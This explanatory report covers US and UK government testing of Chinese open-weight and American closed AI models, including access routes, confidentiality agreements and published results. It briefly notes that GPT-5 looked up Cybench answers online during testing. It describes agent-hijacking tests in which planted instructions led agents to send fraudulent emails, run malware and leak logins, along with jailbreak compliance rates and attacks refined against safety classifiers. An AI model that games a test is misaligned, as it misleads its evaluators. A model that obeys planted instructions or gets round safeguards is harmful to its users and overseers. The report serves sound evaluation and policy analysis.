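# Government testing of Chinese open-weight and American closed AI models: access, confidentiality and what gets published

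## Government testers, open-weight models and closed models

In September 2025, CAISI, a small testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, published a critical report on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. NIST's accompanying press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, said the models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in its work with AI developers by May 2026, including some of models not yet released. The public has seen little of the results of those evaluations.

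Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Governments test them mostly for whether someone could use them to cause harm, such as by breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. How much the public learns from these tests seems to vary with where the model comes from, and people disagree about why.

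### The two testers

The American centre has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which Carvao (2025) read as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling every federal department and agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026; Giella, 2026). Two weeks later Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The centre published its reports on DeepSeek and other Chinese developers as CAISI, so this report uses that name for simplicity.

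CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. According to the list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it is the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It sets up "voluntary agreements" with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, especially those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of "adversaries" and checks the latter for backdoors and malign foreign influence. None of the listed duties lets CAISI require a company to hand over a model.

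Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in early 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It spent its first years in the science and technology department, which the prime minister broke up in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has over a hundred technical experts.

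UK AISI has more people and money than CAISI, but it too relies on developers' goodwill to see a model early. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute has no regulatory power and that developers do not tell its researchers how they build and train their best models. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

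ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, or some $88 million at 2026 exchange rates, which makes the American share nearer a ninth. The New York Times reported a much larger British figure, £360 million, but didn't say what period it covered, so it can't be compared with CAISI's annual funding. The gap may well widen, because the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By November, CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

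### How a tester gets hold of a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program does its job well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

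An open-weight model is one whose developer has put that file on the internet for anyone to take. A user can download DeepSeek's latest model, run it on a private computer or a cloud platform and customise it, as Brookings' *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* explains. Customising can include removing the model's habit of refusing harmful requests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from another Chinese company, the testers warn that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those hold up against trick prompts. Nor can the developer call the copies back. (Openness comes in degrees, a point that Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* makes: a company can publish the weights and keep the training data to itself. For a tester, the weights are what counts.)

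The developer of a closed model keeps its weights. Outsiders send the model text and get text back, either in an app or through an API, a paid connection that lets one program query another. Anyone with a credit card can test a released closed model this way without having the particular test approved. Testing through purchased access therefore counts as consent-free, as does testing a downloaded model. American road-safety officials similarly buy cars from ordinary dealers and crash-test them.

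The resemblance is limited because the maker of a closed model still controls it after the sale. It can monitor queries, change the model overnight or stop the service. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. People who downloaded GLM-5.2 that week can still run it.

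Some tests need more than the public can buy. To see how GLM-5.2 compared with American models in raw ability, CAISI ran versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, the protective layer that developers put around a model. Ordinary customers cannot switch that layer off. For its tests of the safeguards themselves, CAISI went back to the configuration that the public gets. (GLM-5.2 it simply downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran on its own cloud servers.)

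Government testers depend most on the developer before a model is released, when they cannot yet download or buy it. The developer has to give them access, usually under a voluntary testing agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the American centre since August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, MeriTalk reported.

### Why the Chinese models are mostly open and the American ones mostly closed

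In 2025 and 2026, the divide between open-weight and closed models roughly matched the one between Chinese and American developers. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. American companies keep even their less advanced models closed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

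Ordinary business reasons explain much of this. A company with one of the best models in the world can charge for access, and publishing the weights would let any cloud provider sell the same model for less. A challenger has less to lose and needs the attention. Tech Policy Press points out that Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's sudden fame that an open release attracts investors and talent. China's shortage of advanced chips also encourages open releases, because a company without enough chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model, and users who run the model on their own machines reduce that load.

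*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds motives related more to rivalry between states, including prestige, influence and the chance to undermine American labs' revenue. Wide use then leads to more use. By March 2026, developers had put over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, by USCC's count. But Beijing's support has conditions. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and, in the same speech, called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems for AI.

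American developers also have a safety reason for withholding the weights of at least some models. Anthropic did not make its Mythos model public in April 2026 because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. If it had released the weights, it could not have withdrawn them later. But open-weight models are close enough behind for governments to worry about them too. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

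Some Chinese models are closed, and some American ones are open. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, and ByteDance has sold its main Doubao models as a service. In the United States, Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss that August, though it kept its stronger models closed. The U.S. government's AI action plan calls for more open American models, and RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* describes this as a shift for the country.

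### What counts as candour

Counting reports is a crude way to compare what testers disclose. Candour, meaning how fully a tester reports, has at least six parts, and a tester can do well on one and badly on the next:

- whether the published text names the model and its developer
- whether it gives numbers
- whether it describes the methods closely enough for somebody else to repeat the test
- whether it includes findings that the developer would rather not see in print
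- how soon it comes out
- who publishes it, the tester or the developer

Here is an invented case. A government tester sets the same 50 hacking tasks to two models: Heron, an open-weight model that it has downloaded, and Juniper, a closed model that it tries out before release. The results happen to be identical. Each model completes 31 tasks and refuses none. Three weeks after Heron's release the tester publishes this under its own name:

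> Heron completed 31 of 50 intrusion tasks and refused none, although its developer advertises protection against such use. We allowed 300 messages per task. The appendix lists all tasks and settings.

Nothing about Juniper appears for ten months. Then its developer's annual safety review has this sentence:

> A government partner tested one of our models before release and gave us valuable feedback on its safeguards.

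The second text is true, but readers can't learn from it which model the partner tested, how the partner tested it, or that the model complied with every request. By then the public has been using Juniper for most of a year. The developer wrote the text, so the tester has not vouched for anything. If the developer had left the sentence out, no outsider would know that the test took place.

Even the date of a real report can be unclear. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The cover has the 8 July date, but the report gives Z.ai's stock-market value "as of July 17", so someone was evidently still editing it on the day of release. Publication was prompt, but an outsider needs both dates to see how long a finished report waited for release.

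Candour is also different from harshness. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a result favourable to Z.ai. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked the model when it worked as an agent, handling emails and documents by itself. A tester that published a damning verdict without any of its methods would be harsh but not candid.

CAISI also publishes scores for American models, which it tests for comparison in its reports on Chinese models. In the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 that NIST published, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private software engineering test, while the DeepSeek model scored 44%. The public has few reports of this kind that focus on an American model, and especially few based on tests from before the model's release.

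### The structural explanation and its rival

One explanation for the difference has nothing to do with anybody's attitude to China. It is structural, in that it traces what testers publish to how they get access, and it consists of four claims:

1. Testers reach the two kinds of model by different routes. Anyone may download an open-weight model, but only the developer can let a tester into a closed model before release.
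2. The second route brings confidentiality. A developer that shares an unreleased product expects the tester to keep at least some of what it learns private.
3. The developer can close that route. Because the agreement is voluntary, the developer can end, narrow or delay the tester's access (withdrawal, for short).
4. Testers therefore publish less about the models they reach by that route.

The second and third claims describe separate mechanisms. A confidentiality clause forbids the tester to publish, while the threat of withdrawal gives it a reason to hold back, since an embarrassing report could lose it access to the next model. Either mechanism alone could produce the effect described in the fourth claim. The first three claims concern how access works, and documents can largely settle them. The fourth is about cause and effect and is harder to establish, because a tester with a restrictive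 agreement might have kept quiet anyway.

The main alternative explanation is that officials want foreign models criticised and domestic ones protected or kept secret. If so, the terms of access matter little, since the same officials would find another way to the same result. Both explanations can be partly true, but they differ on how testers would treat an American open-weight model. They should be able to report on it as frankly as on a Chinese one if access is what matters, but would treat it more gently if politics is. A critical report on DeepSeek alongside many unpublished evaluations of American models doesn't show which explanation is right, because DeepSeek's models are both Chinese and downloadable.

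## Testing a downloaded model without the developer's consent

When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it needed nothing from the company except the files already online. A tester in that position obtains the weights, reads the licence, runs the model, tests it and publishes results that others can repeat. Several people could interfere with this work, but the developer rarely can once the files are public.

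### From download to publication

DeepSeek's models are on Hugging Face, the site from which CAISI later downloaded GLM-5.2. The University of Notre Dame, in *DeepSeek Explained*, advises people on campus against using the company's own app but considers a locally run copy safe. A developer can prevent testing of this kind by not releasing the model's files, and the Chinese government could forbid their release. After release, the developer can delete its own page and Hugging Face can delete every copy on its site, but copies elsewhere would remain. By April 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub also carried DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told a congressional committee.

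The tester's own government is a more likely obstacle. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, and Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned the app on government devices. A ban worded broadly enough would also stop a government laboratory from downloading the weights.

DeepSeek released R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 under the MIT licence, a short, standard free-software licence that lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the material as long as the copyright notice stays attached. It has no clause about testing or publishing test results, and none that lets the developer withdraw permission. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking under a modified MIT licence, whose one added condition is no obstacle to a government laboratory. It requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users,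 or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

Some licences are stricter. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for the original V3 model ruled out military use, which might be a problem for testers who work for a defence ministry. But to enforce such a term, a developer would have to find out about the test and go to court, and by then the tester would probably have the results.

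Running the model takes hardware and money. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a chip CAISI has used for this work, holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least five H200s and in practice a server with eight. The cloud company supplying the server or whoever controls the tester's budget could stop the test at this stage.

A careless installation can make a model look worse than it is. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it used the developer's recommended settings and repeated GPQA-Diamond, a science test for which DeepSeek had published a score. It got the same score, which ruled out a faulty set-up. For GLM-5.2, CAISI ran a version with weights rounded to 8 bits per number instead of the full 16-bit version, because Z.ai seemed to serve the rounded version to its own customers.

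The developer can't see the questions, limit their number or change the model during testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which a tester can only send text and read the replies, from white-box access, in which the tester can also inspect the model's internal activity and train it further. Downloaded weights give white-box access with no deadline. CAISI has used only part of this access. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the trained-in refusals removed, so it described its misuse results as a lower bound.

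Other people can repeat a test on the same downloaded file. Charnock and colleagues list lasting access to one version as a requirement for independent replication. Private evaluators can also test a model before a government does. METR, a private evaluator, published *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) more than seven months before CAISI's report. It found that V3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took human experts 30 minutes.

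Whether a report is published depends mostly on the tester's superiors. DeepSeek could complain about a report, but the licence gave it no say over one. The Commerce Department could have withheld CAISI's report, but President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as NIST noted in its press release.

### Why nobody can call a copy back

A downloaded model has no connection to its developer. The file contains numbers, and the program that computes with them usually comes from someone else. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford invites readers to check this by running the weights on their own machines and confirming that there is no network traffic, as should be the case. The developer therefore cannot send the model an instruction to stop, and the tester has no account that the developer could close.

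The developer doesn't know where all the copies are, because anyone with the file can pass it on. Deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. A court might order a company to destroy its copy, but only if the developer could identify the company and the courts in its country would help. A tester can later prove that a stored copy matches the original by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a single number in the file changes.

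A tester keeps access to a model it has downloaded even if the developer dislikes its report. The developer cannot take away the evidence, though it can respond by releasing a better model or by no longer publishing weights.

### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's report on DeepSeek is 69 pages long, according to *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (Mireles, 2025). It covers three models: R1, which made the company famous in January 2025; an update called R1-0528; and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private.

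Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran all the models from local weights. That is true of the DeepSeek models but can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, because their developers don't release the weights. CAISI must have accessed those three through a service. It could have run gpt-oss either way.

In its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reprinted scores on eight of the benchmarks for six of the seven models. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

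| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
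| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

NIST's headline comparison matched the best American model against the best DeepSeek model on each test, and the American model won almost every time. The gaps were large in hacking and software but small in general knowledge. DeepSeek fared better in other pairings. Its V3.1 model beat Opus 4 on three of these eight tests and gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that anyone can download, on six.

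CAISI also read the transcripts of test runs to look for cheating. NIST published three instances in which GPT-5 found a Cybench answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if each task was run only once, those three answers would have added at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score, which was 33.5 points higher than V3.1's.

CAISI found that GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 performance benchmarks and was on average 35% cheaper to run. Ticong reported that the comparison covered the full cost of a task, including retries and calls to other software.

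The widest differences were in security. In agent hijacking, somebody plants instructions in the emails or files that an agent reads, to divert it from its job. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents based on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. Ticong reports rates of 37% for DeepSeek's R1 and 4% for the American models on one task, stealing the codes that people use as a second password.

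CAISI also measured how often models complied with plainly malicious requests. When the testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of the requests, while the American reference models answered 8%. Ticong gives similar figures, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. All these rates come from attempts to get around refusals, so they don't measure how often DeepSeek's models refuse malicious requests made directly.

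In the last group of tests, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers agreed with inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the absolute rates were low. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with 5% of the claims in English and 12% in Chinese, and the American models with 2 to 3%. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, it could tell that this behaviour came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

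The China Media Project (2025), an outside group that studies Chinese media, had seen something similar when it classified DeepSeek's answers to sensitive questions over several versions. In December 2024, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions asked in Chinese. The original R1 did so for 30%, and R1-0528 fell back even more often on stock replies that read like official statements. American models have the problem too. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

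### The critics and what can be said in reply

Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece". He has a stake because he makes open models with the refusals removed, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

Hartford complained that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which would have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models and not peculiar to DeepSeek. He also wanted CAISI to include older American models and to test American models for American bias. He overlooked gpt-oss, an open American model that was in the comparison, and knowing the weaknesses of GPT-3 would have been of little use to someone choosing a model in September 2025. Still, with only one American open model, it is hard to separate the effect of openness from the effect of who built the model. NIST's press release also gives a single pooled figure for the American models'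 compliance with malicious requests, so readers can't tell from it how gpt-oss did. The complaint about the missing test for American bias is fair too. CAISI's remit covers foreign influence, which explains the omission, but the measurement is still one-sided.

Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, made the narrower, technical criticism that CAISI's report understated DeepSeek's performance on an important benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to the company's own on several knowledge tests but far lower on SWE-bench Verified. They blamed the gap on CAISI's harness, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and try again.

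They were right that the scores were low. CAISI has since said in its reports that its results on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, harness and limits on length. But the harness lowered American models' scores too. In CAISI's tests, V3.1 scored about 11 points below the 66.0% DeepSeek had announced, GPT-5 about 12 below OpenAI's 74.9%, and Opus 4 about 6 below Anthropic's 72.5%. The weak harness therefore lowered DeepSeek's score and made it look somewhat worse next to Anthropic's model, but it did not create the gap with OpenAI's.

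(Lambert and Brand also disputed the download counts. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Such totals depend heavily on what one counts: OpenAI comes out on top of CAISI's chart thanks to GPT-2, a model from 2019.)

Hartford wrote that CAISI gave no method for its claim about cost per token, the word fragment by which companies bill. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, reported the objection that CAISI based its cost result on the prices of DeepSeek's paid service, even though anyone can run the weights privately, and left out newer and cheaper DeepSeek models.

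Hartford misreads the finding, which was about the cost of finished work. A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it uses more tokens. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro lists output prices of $3.48 per million tokens for that model and $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. If a task takes the OpenAI model 20,000 output tokens and DeepSeek's 30,000, it costs 9 cents with the former and 10.4 cents with the latter, excluding input charges. Running the weights at home replaces those charges with the price of a server, which saves money only for someone who keeps it busy. The report behind the 35% figure omits newer models partly through bad luck, because DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and cut its prices by more than half the day before the report came out. The figure was therefore out of date almost at once. It also rested on a comparison with one American model, a limitation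 that CAISI acknowledged, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

The most serious objection concerns safeguards. A closed model's safeguards can include a second program that screens questions and answers, but a downloaded model does not come with one. CAISI's figures of 94% and 8% may therefore compare a model on its own with a product that includes safeguards. Hartford points out that a sensible business would add its own screening program before offering DeepSeek to customers.

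CAISI's defence, given in its later work on GLM-5.2, is that it tests each model as people would actually use it. Someone who downloads the weights and adds nothing gets a model without outer protection. Testing this way helps a business decide what to install, but it is a poor guide to which company trains its models better. For that comparison, CAISI would have had to test the American models without their outer protection too, which it later did only when measuring abilities. Still, openness can't account for the whole gap, because CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 without outer protection, and that model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests even when the testers tried to get round its refusals.

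Private benchmarks are harder to defend to outsiders because, as Hartford points out, nobody can reproduce them. That takes away part of the advantage of testing a model that everyone can download. CAISI keeps some tests secret because models learn from published questions. Readers have to trust CAISI's results on those tests, but they can check its results on the public benchmarks, which make up most of the table above.

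In the press release, Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff were more careful in the report itself. According to MeriTalk, they made no claim of superiority and acknowledged limitations in their methods. Supporters of a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices cited the findings, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

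A minister's choice of words doesn't change a test score, and sceptics can download the same three models and rerun the public tests. That answers doubts about the scores, but it is less help with doubts about the choice of subject. CAISI's staff also had some part in the message, since they warned in their own text that wider use of the models might pose a risk to national security. Hartford is right that CAISI showed no backdoor and no theft of data in the weights, but he went too far when he wrote that the government was implying espionage, because NIST alleged neither in its press release.

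### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next evaluation was much shorter. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December, using the methods of the DeepSeek report with a larger set of political questions. It judged the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The two tied at 40.0% on Cybench, while Kimi scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on the other hacking test. Kimi's 93.1% on the mathematics test SMT 2025 was the highest score in the comparison, above GPT-5's. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, but these rates can't be compared with V3.1's because the question set was larger. In the first month after its release, people downloaded it only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1 in its first month.

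For its more ambitious evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, dated 1 May 2026, CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks.

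CAISI reports a model's ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI put the DeepSeek model level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the best American models.

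DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a set of abstract puzzles that has never been fully public, they scored 46% and 63%. A tester could produce this contrast by picking tests that suited it, but CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. CAISI's estimate is probably better for unfamiliar work, though it depends on what the nine tests cover, and CAISI estimated one of DeepSeek's hacking scores from a sample of the tasks.

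The report also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI found with similar ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This reversed the 2025 cost finding, and CAISI listed it among the key findings, which counts against the idea that it publishes only what embarrasses Chinese companies. More reports on Chinese models followed that summer, including *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

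### What the weights leave out

Testers who rely on downloads get a model when everyone else does. CAISI published its report on R1 eight months after the model's release, and its report on Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after. An open-weight developer can also sell access to a model before publishing the weights, as NIST says Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. If a test of the downloaded model finds a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer fix it before release. Charnock and colleagues note more generally that a tester without early access cannot warn a developer in time to affect the decision to release.

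Testers can also learn little from the weights about how the model was made. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, noted that DeepSeek released R1 without documentation of its training data or the complete training code, though Hartford praised the company for publishing enough to recreate its work from scratch. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of zero on whether it names the program that collected its web data. Someone had asked about this on the company's GitHub page and got no answer.

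Benchmark scores can't settle one of the main American accusations. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on abilities extracted from American models by training new models on the older ones' answers. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests that analysts can look for linguistic traces of such copying, but it finds no way to determine whether anyone stole actual weights.

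A tester who downloads a model also can't get the developer to explain its behaviour. When R1-0528 began to give more uniform answers on politics than its predecessor, the China Media Project attributed the change to state influence. DeepSeek's engineers could say whether somebody ordered the change or whether it came from new training data, but a tester with only the file has to guess. The tester also has to guess about behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A tester can have all the parameters and still be far from understanding them, and the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The fact that CAISI has not reported a backdoor is therefore less reassuring than Hartford thinks.

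Testing a model's weights does not test the developer's own app. The House Select Committee on the CCP alleged in a report on DeepSeek that the app sends users' data to China, and The Soufan Center found in DeepSeek's privacy policy that the company stores chat histories, internet addresses and keystroke patterns on servers there. This data collection does not occur when a laboratory runs the weights on its own machines. The hosted model may also behave differently from the downloaded one, because the company can add filters or hidden instructions and change them at any time. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it did not query the model through Z.ai's service or other hosting companies, and it cautioned that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

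## Testing an unreleased American model under an agreement

Five American companies have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The text of their agreements isn't public, so outsiders have to infer the terms from press releases, two company blog posts and the general law on government secrets.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a separate memorandum of understanding between each company and the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and to suggest safety improvements to them in close collaboration with its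 British counterpart. NIST described this work as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on promises leading developers had made to his administration.

President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The partnerships survived, but CAISI and the two companies renegotiated them. NIST mentioned the change in May 2026 without dating it, but wrote that the new versions reflect the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directions to CAISI. The White House published the plan in July 2025, so the parties presumably finished renegotiating between then and May 2026.

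Outsiders can only guess what changed in the contract text. In its 2024 press release, NIST wrote about safety risks and ways to mitigate them. In the 2026 release, it wrote about national security and the state of international AI competition, and did not mention Britain. But a press release is weak evidence of a contract's terms, and CAISI was still working with UK AISI in the summer of 2025.

CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Just before giving this figure, NIST listed pre-release tests, assessments of released models and other research, and it counted "such evaluations" together, so the total need not mean 40 unreleased models. Several evaluations may also concern one model at different stages. Most presumably involved OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers with announced agreements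 before that day.

The legal form of these documents matters because one form, the cooperative research and development agreement, has its own secrecy rule. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents appear to be memoranda of understanding instead. NIST used that term for the 2024 documents, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs." NIST has called its documents with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only "agreements", which could mean either form.

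A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do but isn't enforceable in court. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, but that was a reporter's explanation of the term, not a clause from the documents. The parties may also have signed other documents. A company would normally want a non-disclosure agreement before handing over an unreleased product, and that agreement can be binding even if the memorandum isn't. Neither side has confirmed that any such documents exist.

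The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, but nobody appears to have publicly requested these memoranda. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, Feathers asked NIST for the papers of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a much larger group of outside organisations that advised the institute. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to four other government offices and concerned the White House's separate, unpublished framework for reviewing models. A request to NIST for the five agreements would at least require the agency to release them or give a legal reason for refusing.

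### What each side gives

The developer mainly contributes the model, often in more than one version. NIST says developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, but it does not say that the agreements require this.

Testers want versions without safeguards because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model refuses 45 of 50 hacking tasks, the tester learns very little about whether it could have done them. The tester can measure the model's ability with the safeguards off, then turn them back on to measure how well they contain it. A company needs to know both before it releases the model, and so does a government worried about what happens when someone gets around the safeguards.

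Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) contains the most detailed public list of what a developer has handed over to government testers. The company supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against one layer of protection after another. The unprotected model also served as a baseline. A model that has been tricked into answering may still give a useless answer, so testers need to compare its answer with the unprotected model's to tell how much harm got through.

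The most important safeguard in these tests was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers. Ordinary users see only whether the classifiers block a message, but Anthropic showed the government testers the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change of wording had brought them closer to getting through. Anthropic also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the specific requests its policy prohibits.

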